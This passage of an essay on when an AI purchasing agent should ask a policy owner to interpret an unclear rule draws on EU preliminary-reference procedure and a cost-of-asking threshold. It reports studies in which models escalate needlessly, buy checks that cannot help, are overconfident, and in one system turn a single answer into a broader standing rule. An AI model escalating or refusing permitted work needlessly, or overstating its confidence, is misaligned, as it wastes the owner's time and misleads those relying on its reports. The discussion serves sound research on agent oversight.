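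The agent can check the panel by mixing in easy cases, such as an order for a $20,000 server, which plainly needs a second quote, and one for $30 of printer paper, which plainly doesn't. If the panel splits on those, its disagreement about the subscription is weak evidence that the rule is doubtful.

### What the owner would choose

Entropy measures how much readers disagree, so it is the same whether nine of ten favour the annual reading or nine of ten favour the monthly one. The head of procurement may side with the minority. All five models that He and colleagues tested leaned on average towards broad readings that serve a rule's purpose, which for the subscription would favour counting the whole year. If the head of procurement set the limit at $5,000 to spare people paperwork on small monthly bills, a panel that almost unanimously counted the whole year would be wrong.

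One insurance claim that Purushothama and colleagues used shows how much a model's judgment can differ from people's. A sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged the walls. The policy covered "escape of water". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of the people who read the claim did.

High entropy shows that the text divides readers, but the head of procurement may know exactly what the rule means and be able to answer in a sentence. Making judgments consistent does not guarantee that they match the rulemaker's intent, as He and colleagues accept, and neither their experiments nor those of Zhang and colleagues compared a panel's verdicts with later rulings by a policy's owner. An agent can still treat the majority's reading as a prediction of the owner's ruling, much as a federal court makes an Erie guess, but a nine-to-one vote does not mean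 that the prediction has a 90% chance of being right.

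## Setting the threshold by the cost of asking and the cost of error

Suppose the purchasing agent has a sound estimate, based on how finance records card payments, that there is an 80% chance the head of procurement would rule that "purchase" means each monthly payment. Under that ruling, the agent could place the order with one quote. Whether 80% is high enough to order without asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble it would be to ask.

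Let p be the probability that the reading is right. Acting on it costs nothing if it is right and the full error cost if it is wrong, so acting costs (1 − p) × error cost on average. Asking costs the same either way. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × error cost > asking cost

which is the same as

p < 1 − (asking cost ÷ error cost)

An agent should ask when its confidence is below a threshold, which is 1 minus the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake. Suppose a question takes up $50 of the head of procurement's time, and the company overpays by $200 if the agent skips a second quote that the rule required. The threshold is 1 − 50/200, or 75%, so an agent that is 80% sure no second quote is required should place the order. Its expected loss is $40, less than the cost of asking. If a mistake would cost $2,000, the threshold is 97.5% and the expected loss at 80% confidence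 is $400, so the agent should ask. If a mistake would cost less than $50, as with an order for $30 of printer paper, the threshold is below zero and the agent should not ask, however unsure it is.

The opposite mistake, collecting a second quote that the rule didn't require, wastes perhaps $80 of staff time. If the annual reading has an even chance of being right, the expected cost is $40 for collecting the quote and $100 for placing the order without it. The agent should therefore collect the quote without asking, even though it is about as uncertain as it can be. With these figures, asking is worth its $50 cost only if the probability that the annual reading is right lies between 25% and 37.5%.

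Decision theorists call the improvement an agent can expect from an answer the value of information, and a question is worth asking if that value exceeds the cost of asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, estimate this value before each question in tasks such as booking flights and diagnosing illnesses. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A fixed confidence threshold did well only when the researchers retuned it for each task and each cost of asking, as the rule would predict.

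### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes the owner's answer is correct. The head of procurement's ruling settles what the policy means, but it can still mislead the agent if, say, the question didn't mention the twelve-month commitment. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the threshold for a helper who may be wrong. The probability that the helper is right replaces the 1 in the formula. If the answer leads to the right action 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 70% for the $200 error and from 97.5% to 92.5% for the $2,000 error.

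The calculation also assumes that the answer arrives immediately. If waiting costs the department $100, asking costs $150 in total and the threshold for a $200 error drops to 25%. When several agents share one person, each question can also delay the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that an agent's own uncertainty is therefore not enough to decide whether to ask.

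The agent should not set the costs itself, because an agent trying to finish an order could justify almost any reading of the policy by setting the cost of error too low. The company can set a few figures in advance, such as one for orders it can cancel and another for those it can't.

The remaining assumption, and the one most likely to fail, is that the agent is calibrated. When it reports 80% confidence, it must be right about 80% of the time.

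### A fixed standard of doubt

CILFIT's standard of no reasonable doubt does not vary with the stakes. A court of last instance needs the same certainty in a case about one passenger's compensation as in a case about a railway-cleaning contract. As an exception, a court must meet a stricter standard and not have "the slightest doubt" before it keeps an unlawful measure in force.

Any fixed standard of certainty implies a fixed ratio between the cost of a mistake and the cost of asking. The Court of Justice has never put a number on reasonable doubt, but if the standard were 95% certainty, it would be exactly right only where a mistake costs 20 times as much as a reference. Courts applying it would refer too many minor questions and too few serious ones.

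A court still has good reasons to use a fixed threshold. A judge can see what the losing party stands to lose, but can hardly estimate the harm a misreading does in later cases. Different judges would choose different figures for that harm, and the result might be as uneven as American certification. A judge who preferred not to refer could justify it by picking a low figure. And if judges could decide small claims with less certainty, people with small claims would get less reliable law.

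However, a standard that officially disregards cost doesn't stop judges from considering it. The Court's survey found national courts citing delay as a reason not to refer. If the costs were stated, others could at least criticize them.

The case for a fixed standard is mostly weaker for a company, because the same organization pays for both the questions and the mistakes, and it can give every agent the same figures. The case is stronger for policies that protect people, such as rules on safety or access to medical records, because a dollar figure for a breach would be close to arbitrary. For those policies, the company could require the agent to ask whenever a second reading is reasonable.

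### One reading, many purchases

At 95% confidence, the expected loss on a single order is 5% of $200, or $10, which does not justify a $50 question. Now suppose the same reading will govern 40 subscriptions over the year and nobody will correct it. The expected loss is $400, and one question would avoid it. For n purchases the threshold becomes

1 − asking cost ÷ (n × error cost)

which for 40 purchases is 1 − 50/8,000, or 99.375%.

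This extension is illustrative, and the studies discussed here did not test it. It assumes that every error costs the same, that one ruling settles all 40 orders, and that no review would catch a mistaken reading. If a review would catch the mistake after ten purchases, the threshold is 97.5%. An agent that is 95% sure should ask if it expects its reading to apply to more than five purchases.

The expected loss is $400 whether or not copies of the agent make the same mistakes. If they all read the policy the same way, the company has a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing $8,000. If they make mistakes independently, it will probably lose a few hundred dollars. Asking is worthwhile in both cases because a single answer covers every order.

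But if each copy considered only its own order, none would ask. Each would calculate an expected loss of $10 and correctly decide to act, and the company would bear the $400 loss. The company therefore has to supply n, for instance from last year's count of subscriptions, or tell the agent which questions recur.

A national court has a similar problem, because the parties care about their own case but a wrong reading can harm other people in later cases. The EU's concern with uniform case-law in effect takes those later cases into account. On this view, it makes sense to demand near-certainty from a last-instance court even when little money is at stake, because its reading may govern many disputes.

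The calculation also supports Bobek's proposal to drop the duty for questions that will not recur, except where a single mistake would be very expensive. But it leaves out part of what the courts care about. If two departments treat identical orders differently, staff may find that unfair even if the company loses nothing. The company would have to raise the error cost to account for that.

### The thresholds models use

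*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the single-case formula and measures the thresholds that eight language models apply when they are not told the costs. In the four main tasks, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher. A fifth dataset, of dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a side check.

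Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a hint about how reliable a simple rule was for such cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction. In the second, it received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human.

The researchers compared cases with different hinted accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which each model would pass half of its cases on. This implicit threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for the larger of two Qwen3.5 models, 91% for GPT-5-nano, and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure above 100%, which comes from extending a fitted line, means the model would tend to pass most cases on even if the hint made its prediction look certain. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

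Only the thresholds above 100% are wrong in themselves. By the formula, 53% suits a workplace where an error is about twice as bad as a question, and 91% suits one where it is about eleven times as bad. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would switch from one threshold to the other without having decided to.

The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a type of case, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close to its actual accuracy on average (80% against 78%), but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. A company should therefore check an agent's calibration separately for each kind of question, such as software subscriptions and travel.

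Next, the researchers told two of the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as passing the case on, which makes the right threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model made the choice this threshold requires.

| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
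| Hint, stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs did little for Qwen until it could also reason at length. Fine-tuning (further training) worked better, using examples that showed the calculation step by step: read the accuracy from the hint, work out the error rate, multiply by the cost ratio, and compare. Qwen3.5-9B then chose correctly 100% of the time with the original wording, including on the film task, which was not in the training examples.

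Without the hint, the score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of four. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. So the training had taught it how to apply the formula but not how to estimate its own accuracy.

All eight models are now outdated. Mixtral 8x7B dates from 2023, and newer generations have replaced GPT-5 and Qwen3.5. The tasks also differ from the purchasing agent's problem, because they required predicting people's behaviour rather than interpreting a policy, and the agent gets no reliable hint about how often its readings of "purchase" are right.

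### Following a stated cost

Training can also teach a model to ask less often as the penalty for asking rises. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on ambiguous questions, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. The model could guess, answer for several meanings, or ask which was meant. Its instructions gave a penalty for each clarifying question and each word, and its score was its accuracy minus those penalties.

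A second model, which knew the intended meaning, played the user. Because a lucky guess can earn a high score, the researchers worked out which action scored best on average across all the meanings of a question. They trained only on conversations that took that action. An agent trained on past rulings would need the same precaution, or it would learn to guess in cases where a guess had happened to match the ruling.

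In Berant and colleagues' experiment, the trained model asked in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for questions, 43% when each question lost it 2 points out of 100, and 18% when each lost it 20. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties that had not appeared in training. Without such training, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty rose, going from 24% to 50%, while Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, going from 34% to 22%. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, likewise reports that training improved both how well a coding model asked for help and how many tasks it completed. The simulated user in Berant and colleagues' experiment always knew the answer, though, whereas a policy's owner may never have thought about the question.

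Studies of untrained models seem to conflict. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models accepted or declined jobs roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) let ten models answer or decline exam questions and penalized wrong answers by up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models hardly ever declined, whatever the penalty.

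The difference in stakes probably explains much of this. With $1 to win or lose, a model only has to decline jobs it is more likely to fail than complete. In the exam experiment too, the models' decisions mostly matched their stated confidence when the penalty was at most five times the reward, but stopped matching once the penalty reached ten times the reward. On this evidence, a model may behave sensibly on everyday orders but fail to become more careful when an error costs $2,000.

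Wang, Zhou and colleagues took each model's stated confidence and applied the threshold outside the model. On the hardest questions, with high penalties, this raised the average score of all ten models. But every score stayed below zero, the score a model would have earned by declining every question, because the models' stated confidence was too high.

More recent models are better at the calculation. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on when to rely on a fallible partner and when to pay for a check. The models were told the costs and the rules governing the partner's reliability. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the lowest expected cost 99.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 85.0% of the time, and bought a check in 29 of the 32 cases where none was worth its price. In 17 of those 32 cases, no result could have improved the next decision, but it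 still bought a check in 15. An agent with that habit would ask the head of procurement what "purchase" means even with two quotes already on file.

It therefore seems safest for the agent to report a probability and for an ordinary program to compare it with the threshold. Shaikh recommends a similar separation, partly because the estimate then stays usable when the costs change. If the head of procurement's time becomes scarcer, the company can change one number without retraining anything.

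### Why calibration limits the rule

An overconfident agent in effect uses a lower threshold than the one it was given. If it reports 98% confidence in rulings that are right 88% of the time, it will pass a 97.5% threshold and act. If an error costs $2,000, the expected loss from acting is $240, while asking would have cost $50.

Shaikh limits how much this waste can be. If an agent uses the correct threshold, miscalibration adds at most the cost of an error multiplied by the average gap between the agent's stated probability and the true one. With a $2,000 error and an average gap of five percentage points, the limit is $100 per order, twice what it would cost to ask about every order. The calculation guarantees that a threshold is better than always asking only if the average gap is under 2.5 points.

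The worst mistakes are those an agent makes confidently, because it has no sign that anything is wrong and so no threshold can catch them. In a simulation, Shaikh made some of the cases an agent would get wrong look exactly like cases it would get right. As these cases rose from zero to 30% of the failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases in which the agent asked for help fell from 47% to 37%. Shaikh's test on real models was narrow, with one small coding model passing programming tasks to a larger one. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one had failed, which suggests that questions an agent gets wrong may also be hard for its helper.

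Strong recent models can be badly overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its estimates for 87 of them averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Unsolved research problems are an extreme test, since nobody knows in advance how hard they are. The model still did better on the conjectures it rated higher, settling 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

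An organization can use estimates like these after correcting them against the agent's record. If an agent's readings are right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, the organization can treat 90% as 70%. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) compared systems that return a probability for each decision. One with a built-in calibration step had an average calibration error of 2.6%, while a version of Google's Gemma without one had an error of 19.1%. The Gemma model was 79% accurate, but its confidence averaged 98%, so a threshold would rarely have made it ask.

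Translation cannot help if the estimates carry no information about which readings are wrong. An agent that says 90% about every order, and is right about 90% of them, is perfectly calibrated. But it can't tell its good readings from its bad ones, so it would never ask under a 75% threshold and always ask under a 97.5% one. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) also makes the point that calibration gives a threshold its meaning but cannot fix confidence estimates that are only weakly related to errors.

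The translation from stated confidence to accuracy also has to be based on the kind of question the agent will face. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were each right on 97.1% of easy questions about charts. Their average stated confidence was 98% and 89% respectively, so applying a 95% threshold to both would give very different results despite their equal accuracy. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, their accuracy was 83% and 89% respectively, even when the folder held only relevant files. A company that calibrated either model on the chart questions would therefore have trusted it too much on the document questions.

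There is little evidence about policies specifically. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested a fairly similar decision, using cases based on accident reports and emergency records. In each case, a model had to comply with a request, refuse it or pass it to a higher authority. Eight older models chose correctly 59% of the time on average and escalated needlessly in about 4% of cases. When three specialist copies of the model first looked for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight, needless escalation rose to 28% and accuracy fell to 55%. The specialist prompts had made the models more cautious even though the costs of asking and of error had not changed.

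Most tests of agents under written policies can't measure calibration on unclear rules, because they accept only one action as correct. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an airline policy under which agents disagree about whether a passenger who upgrades the cabin may then change the flight. Either reading is defensible, so scoring agents against one of them gives little evidence of how the airline would rule. *DRIP-R* (2026), which tests agents on a real retailer's policies, describes agents' behaviour under several such ambiguities as largely unexplored.

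A company can collect its own evidence by having the agent record a prediction and a probability before each ruling. A 75% threshold is fairly easy to check this way, but a high threshold takes many more rulings. To be reasonably sure that the agent is right at least 97.5% of the time when it claims that much confidence, the company would need about 120 such predictions with no errors. Few owners will ever rule on that many questions about one policy, so for expensive or irreversible steps, a list of actions the agent must always ask about is more dependable than a threshold nobody can verify.

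## Writing the question and following the answer

Once the purchasing agent decides to ask, its question must give the head of procurement enough information to rule on the two-quote policy without reading the vendor's contract or talking to the employee. Judges in Luxembourg likewise know little about an Italian cleaning contract unless somebody tells them. Both court procedures therefore specify what the asking court must send.

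### What a request must contain

Article 94 of the Court of Justice's rules of procedure requires the text of the questions and three further items:

- a summary of the dispute and the relevant facts, or at least the facts on which the questions rest
- the content of any national rules that may apply, with national case-law where it is relevant
- the reasons that led the court to ask about particular EU provisions, and how those provisions relate to the national law in the case

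In the last item, a court explains why the answer matters. Szpunar (2025), in *Vade mecum*, gives judges a model request about a consumer who paid for goods that never arrived, in a country that requires mediation before a lawsuit. The imaginary judge asks whether the EU directive on consumer rights rules out this requirement, and explains that the court cannot decide the claim without knowing. An agent can be more specific by stating what it will do under each possible answer, so that the reader can check that the question matters.

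The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gives national courts more practical advice in its recommendations, published in German as *Empfehlungen an die nationalen Gerichte bezüglich der Vorlage von Vorabentscheidungsersuchen* (2024). A national court should wait until it can describe the facts and legal issues precisely, which may mean hearing both sides first. It should write the request simply, and about ten pages are often enough. The questions belong in a separate part of the request and must make sense without the rest.

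The Court has a practical reason for wanting questions that make sense on their own. Every member state receives the request and may comment on it. If a request is long, Article 98 of the rules lets the Court translate a summary rather than the full text, but the summary must include the questions in full. The questions may therefore be the only part of the asking court's text that a government receives in its own language. A head of procurement who reads the first lines of a message between meetings is in much the same position.

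Many US states have based their procedure on a version of the Uniform Certification of Questions of Law Act, a model statute last revised in 1995. The Act requires the federal court to send the question, the relevant facts, the lawyers' names, and an acknowledgement that the state court may reword the question. If the parties can't agree on the facts, the federal court must determine them.

A former set of UK court rules, *Request to the European Court for a Preliminary Ruling*, required judges to indicate whether the facts were proved, admitted or assumed. An agent could use similar labels when, for example, it has read the cancellation terms itself but has only the employee's word that the project will last a year.

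### Two requests that failed to explain themselves

In the Italian railway-cleaning case, the Council of State twice sent questions without explaining why they mattered. Its first request, in 2016, cited the procurement directive, a list of treaty articles and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice answered on the directive. As Bobek recounts, it refused to answer on most of the treaty articles because the Italian judges had not explained how those articles were relevant to the dispute. It rejected the part about the Charter because the Italian rules did not implement EU law.

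The second request included two questions about the substance of the dispute that together cited twelve treaty articles, two articles of the Charter and two social charters, mostly from a list the contractors had drawn up. The Court found both questions inadmissible under Article 94, again because nobody had explained the relevance of these provisions. Millet thinks the provisions had no connection with the case, so a fuller explanation might not have made the questions admissible. But a judge who had tried to write one might have noticed the problem before sending the questions.

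The contractors also complained, more specifically, that in its first ruling the Court had assumed the contract could not be extended, as the invitation to tender stated, whereas Italian authorities often extend such contracts, sometimes indefinitely. That was at least a concrete reason why the answer might change, but the new questions did not mention it. An agent would make the same mistake if it listed every company policy containing the word "purchase" and left the head of procurement to work out which ones mattered.

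An incomplete request isn't always rejected, because Article 101 allows the Court to ask the national court for clarification and set a deadline. The head of procurement can also ask the agent for clarification, but each extra exchange uses up time the agent was supposed to save.

### A bad question and a good one

Here is a poor way to ask about the $450-a-month subscription:

> An employee wants some software at $450 a month. That's well under the $5,000 limit, so can I go ahead with one quote? It's fairly urgent.

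The message leaves out the twelve-month commitment, so the head of procurement has no reason to suspect a problem. In it, the agent presents the monthly reading as a fact and asks permission for one order. If the head of procurement replies "yes", the agent won't know whether "purchase" means a payment or whether the order just seemed too small to worry about. The head of procurement also can't tell from "fairly urgent" when an answer would come too late to be useful.

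A better message would be:

> In the rule "purchases above $5,000 need two quotes", does "purchase" mean each payment, or the total we commit to pay under a contract? I have an order for software at $450 a month, and we have one quote. I've read the contract, which runs for twelve months and doesn't let us cancel early, so the total is $5,400. If each payment counts separately, I'll place the order now. Finance's records support this reading, because they list each card charge as a purchase. If the total counts, I'll get a second quote first. The reason for that reading is that a vendor could otherwise avoid the rule by billing monthly. I found no earlier ruling, and about 40 orders a year depend on the answer. I need it by 3 p.m. on Thursday, when the vendor's price expires.

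The head of procurement could rule after reading only the first sentence. The order is an example that shows the doubt is real. The figure of 40 should include only orders that the two readings would treat differently, since counting every subscription would exaggerate the question's importance. The deadline should come from a real event, because if the agent marks everything urgent, the head of procurement can't tell which question to answer first.

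After asking, the agent also has to report changes. *Preliminary ruling references* (Düsterhaus, 2025) explains that national courts must tell the Court of Justice if the parties settle or the case otherwise ends. Similarly, if the employee cancels the order, the agent should tell the head of procurement and remove the deadline. The head of procurement may still want to answer for the sake of the other orders. A company can allow this, even though the Court of Justice needs a live dispute.

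### Rewording the question

The better message asks what the policy means and leaves the agent to decide the order. EU procedure divides the work in the same way. The CJEU's recommendations exclude questions about the facts of a dispute and about the meaning of national law. Broberg (2014) similarly writes in *Preliminary References to the European Court of Justice* that the Court does not act as a court of appeal when it gives a preliminary ruling.

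Courts often send questions that cross this line, and the Court of Justice rewords them. In the second cleaning request, the Council of State asked whether certain Italian provisions were "consistent with EU law", which, taken literally, asked the Court to judge Italian legislation. Extracts published by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, show that the Court combined the two overlapping questions and asked whether the EU provisions preclude national legislation of that kind. The head of procurement could do the same with the bad message by ignoring "can I go ahead?" and ruling on what "purchase" means.

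Rewording a question can also remove a bias from it. In *Alchaster* (2024), a man resisted surrender to the United Kingdom for trial on terrorism charges because the rules on release from prison had become harsher since the alleged offences. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether it could conclude that he faced no real risk of a breach of the EU Charter, or had to inquire further. Its question listed eight considerations, most of which favoured surrender. One was that nobody had suggested any appreciable difference between the relevant article of the Charter and its counterpart in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Irish judges had already ruled out a breach of the Convention, so by including this consideration they came close to assuming the answer.

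Szpunar sets the Court's version of the question beside the original. The Court's version is less than half as long and omits that consideration. The question becomes whether a court that has relied on the United Kingdom's general guarantees to rule out a breach of the Convention must still assess the risk under the Charter.

The Uniform Act expressly allows state courts to reword questions. This is useful because a federal judge unfamiliar with a state's law may offer a choice between two readings when the state's judges favour a third. Similarly, the head of procurement might answer the agent's question with "count whatever we can't get out of". That amount is not the monthly payment, and it is only sometimes the full contract price. It is $5,400 for a contract with no early cancellation, but $1,350 for a year's subscription that the company can cancel free of charge after three months.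 After a reworded answer, the agent should check that it can now decide what to do with the order, because if it can't, the head of procurement has answered a different question.

Whoever asks for a ruling should not be the only source of facts. *The law and facts of the preliminary reference procedure*, by Passalacqua and Costamagna, finds that the national judge is the Court's main source of information but that others also contribute. The parties, the member states and the European Commission can all submit observations. An agent could similarly copy the employee into its message, since the employee may know that the vendor has just changed its cancellation terms.

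### Whether the agent should propose an answer

A court that refers a question to the Court of Justice may also say how it would answer it. The recommendations suggest that this is most useful when time is short, and Article 107 of the rules requires it, as far as possible, from a court that requests the urgent procedure. An agent has similar reasons to propose an answer. It has already read the policy and the contract, and the head of procurement can approve a proposed reading in one word.

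The objection to proposing an answer is that it may steer the ruling. A busy owner may accept the recommended reading without thinking about the other one. The agent may also be biased, because it works for an employee who wants the order to go through. *National Courts Proposing Answers to the Questions Referred for Preliminary Ruling* (Petrić, 2024) reviews surveys and interviews in which some national judges worry about appearing partial for a similar reason. Others fear damage to their reputation if the Court rejects their answer.

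Petrić read all 720 requests that the Court of Justice received between July 2018 and January 2020, and found some indication of the asking court's view in 263 of them, or 36.5%. In 99 requests, the asking court had explained its reasoning fully enough to compare with the later judgment. These requests contained 132 questions, and the Court of Justice gave the proposed answer to 72 of them, or 54.5%. It agreed with last-instance courts no more often than with lower courts.

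A match rate near one half suggests that the Court doesn't simply adopt what national judges propose. It doesn't show how often a proposal changed the result, because measuring that would require comparing similar questions with and without a proposal. The Court is also harder to influence than a head of procurement, who may have only the agent's message. It receives arguments from governments and the Commission, and a lawyer who specializes in the relevant national law prepares a note on each request, as Klages (2025) describes in *Tips and recommendations on a preliminary reference*.

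Petrić also compared the courts' arguments. In 22 questions, the national court's reasoning was similar or very close to the Court's, and all 22 answers matched. In 91 questions, the two courts shared few or no arguments, and only 32 answers matched. Part of this pattern is to be expected, since judges who reason alike usually reach the same result. It still suggests that a proposed answer deserves little weight without its arguments, so the agent's message is better if it gives the main argument for each reading.

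For most questions, the agent should leave its recorded prediction out of the message. If the agent tells the head of procurement that it is 80% sure of the monthly reading and gets agreement, the company can't tell whether the agent predicted the ruling or influenced it. When an answer is due within the hour, a proposed answer may save enough time to justify including it, but the agent should then mark that prediction so nobody counts it as an independent test.

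### Whom the answer binds

Under both procedures the court that asked must follow the answer, and other national courts can rely on a preliminary ruling too.

In a company, a ruling on "purchase" should bind every copy of the agent and every human buyer the policy covers. The number of orders it settles depends largely on the question. A "yes" to the bad message settles one order, while an answer to the better message settles about 40 a year. But a reply that stays in one agent's conversation won't make the company's purchasing consistent, because staff can't follow a ruling they don't know about.

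A ruling may also affect past decisions. In *Denkavit italiana* (1980), the Court of Justice held that its interpretation of a rule normally applies from the date the rule came into force, though it can limit this in exceptional cases. If the head of procurement rules that the total counts, earlier subscriptions bought on one quote would have broken the policy. But the head of procurement has more freedom than the Court and may prefer to apply the new reading only to future orders. If many past orders are affected, the agent should ask about them in the same message.

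### Asking again

A national court may ask again if it can't understand or apply the ruling, or if it has a new question or new considerations to offer. Under Article 104, the usual procedure for interpreting the Court's judgments doesn't apply to preliminary rulings, so a party who finds one unclear has to persuade the national court to ask again.

Each of these grounds calls for a different message. An agent that can't apply "count whatever we can't get out of" should quote those words and describe the difficult case, such as a contract that renews automatically unless the company gives notice. For a fresh question, it should write a complete new request, including why the answer matters. The Council of State's second set of questions lacked this. For a new consideration, it should say which fact the head of procurement didn't have and how that fact might change the ruling. The contractors'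 point about extended contracts would have fitted this form well. Without such a requirement, an employee who dislikes the answer could have the agent resend the original question in different words.

### Turning an answer into a standing rule

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a user's answers for later cases. The system organizes university seminars by emailing speakers and assigning them to dates, and it follows policies written in plain language, such as one on when to send a reminder. Its edge-case detector compares each speaker's reply with these policies. If none covers the reply, the system asks the user what to do.

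In the researchers' main example, a professor asks to speak over Zoom and no policy mentions remote talks. The system asks the user, a doctoral student, whether to confirm Zoom or insist on in-person attendance. The student types "Zoom is allowed." The system answers the professor and adds a rule allowing Zoom when speakers request it. If another speaker makes the same request, the system can apply the rule without asking the student.

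This saves the user from answering the same question twice, but the resulting rule can be broader than the user intended. In the example, the question was about one professor, and the system turned the reply into a rule for everyone. The student may have made an exception for a distinguished guest and still want other students to attend in person. It would have been safer to ask "May any speaker present over Zoom?", the kind of general question that the Court of Justice wants from national judges.

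Long and colleagues tested the detector on 100 scenarios that people had checked. It classified 79% correctly without examples, 88% with examples, and 93% when it also had the existing policies. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate missed gaps from needless questions, which have very different consequences. The researchers also used 30 scenarios from user sessions to test whether the system could find the policies relevant to the current state of the planning. The best version had an F1 score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of retrieved policies that were relevant with the share of relevant policies that the system retrieved. A stored answer is useless if the agent can't find it, and this system had some trouble finding rules it already had.

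Ten people then used the system in simulations on two consecutive days. Their average rating of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. One participant reported skimming other parts of the system because it flagged information it lacked, which is reasonable only if the detector misses very little. Participants also grew more comfortable letting the system send most kinds of email without approval, but not emails asking for clarification. This suggests that people may want to check an agent's questions before it sends them.

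Two organizers also used the system for three real events, lasting between 4 and 12 days. They had to approve every action, so these trials could not show what would happen if a bad rule operated unsupervised. Neither component test covered the step from a reply to a standing rule. The closest evidence is a rise from 5.50 to 6.12 out of 7 in the participants' rating of how well the policies and email templates matched their values. That rating measures satisfaction, and the participants may not have met a case where a rule went too far.

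The tests also covered only scheduling, and the user who answered a question was normally the person whose policies the system followed. In the purchasing example, an employee makes the request, the head of procurement gives the ruling, and many other people are bound by it. An error in storing the answer would therefore affect more people, and the person who made the ruling might not notice.

A company could reduce this risk by having the head of procurement approve the stored rule as well as answer the question. The agent would draft a sentence such as "For the two-quote rule, count the total that the company cannot avoid paying", apply it to last year's orders, and list those it would have treated differently. If the list includes the cloud storage billed by use, which has no committed total, the head of procurement can add an exception before any agent relies on the rule. The company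 should store the approved sentence with the original question and answer, the date, and the version of the policy it interprets, so that a later reader can see what the head of procurement knew when answering.

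## Acting while the answer is pending, late or refused

Suppose the purchasing agent sends its question about the word "purchase" on Tuesday morning and asks for an answer by 3 p.m. on Thursday, when the vendor's price expires. The head of procurement may answer in time, answer a week late, send the question back or never reply. The agent needs to know what to do with the order in each case. Courts face the same problem, but they wait much longer for answers.

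### How long the Court of Justice takes

Preliminary rulings took 16.9 months on average in 2025, down from 17.2 months in 2024, according to Gaudissart. The Court of Justice registered 580 new requests, the most in five years, and closed 561, leaving 772 pending at the end of the year. At that pace, the Court would need about 16.5 months to clear them even if national courts sent no new questions.

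The Court has two fast tracks, the urgent procedure and the expedited procedure. In 2025, 88 cases of all kinds, about a tenth of those brought, included a request or proposal to use one of them. The Court used the urgent procedure in four cases and the expedited procedure in three, including one on its President's own initiative. A fast track saves a great deal of time. The Court registered *Kachev*, an urgent case, in 2025 and gave judgment on 20 May that year, less than five months later. But the fast tracks work only if most cases don't use them, because the same judges also decide the ordinary cases.

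The EU has also added capacity by transferring requests in six technical fields to the General Court: value added tax, excise duties, the Customs Code, the tariff classification of goods, passengers' compensation, and trading in greenhouse gas emission allowances. The General Court received 65 requests in 2025, about a tenth of the 645 that national courts sent. Without the transfer, the Court of Justice would have taken in 84 more requests than it closed, rather than 19 more. The Court of Justice sorts the requests, so national judges don't have to work out which court will answer.

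A company can copy this arrangement. The head of procurement could let a deputy rule on software subscriptions and phone contracts, and keep one inbox for all questions so that agents needn't know who handles what. A deputy can also rule when the owner is away. Gaudissart notes that one judge's seat at the Court of Justice had been vacant since February 2024, and that another stood empty for a year after a judge died. Two missing judges slow the court down, but if a policy has only one owner, nobody can rule on it while that person is on leave.

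Backlogs also grow when many people have the same doubt at once. Italian courts sent 110 requests in 2025, half of them in February, largely because of a wave of asylum cases about what counts as a "safe country of origin". If forty copies of the purchasing agent each asked what "purchase" means, the head of procurement would have to open forty messages to answer a single question. Before sending a question, the agent should check whether the same question is already pending and, if so, add its order to the existing request.

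### A refused question and a contested guess

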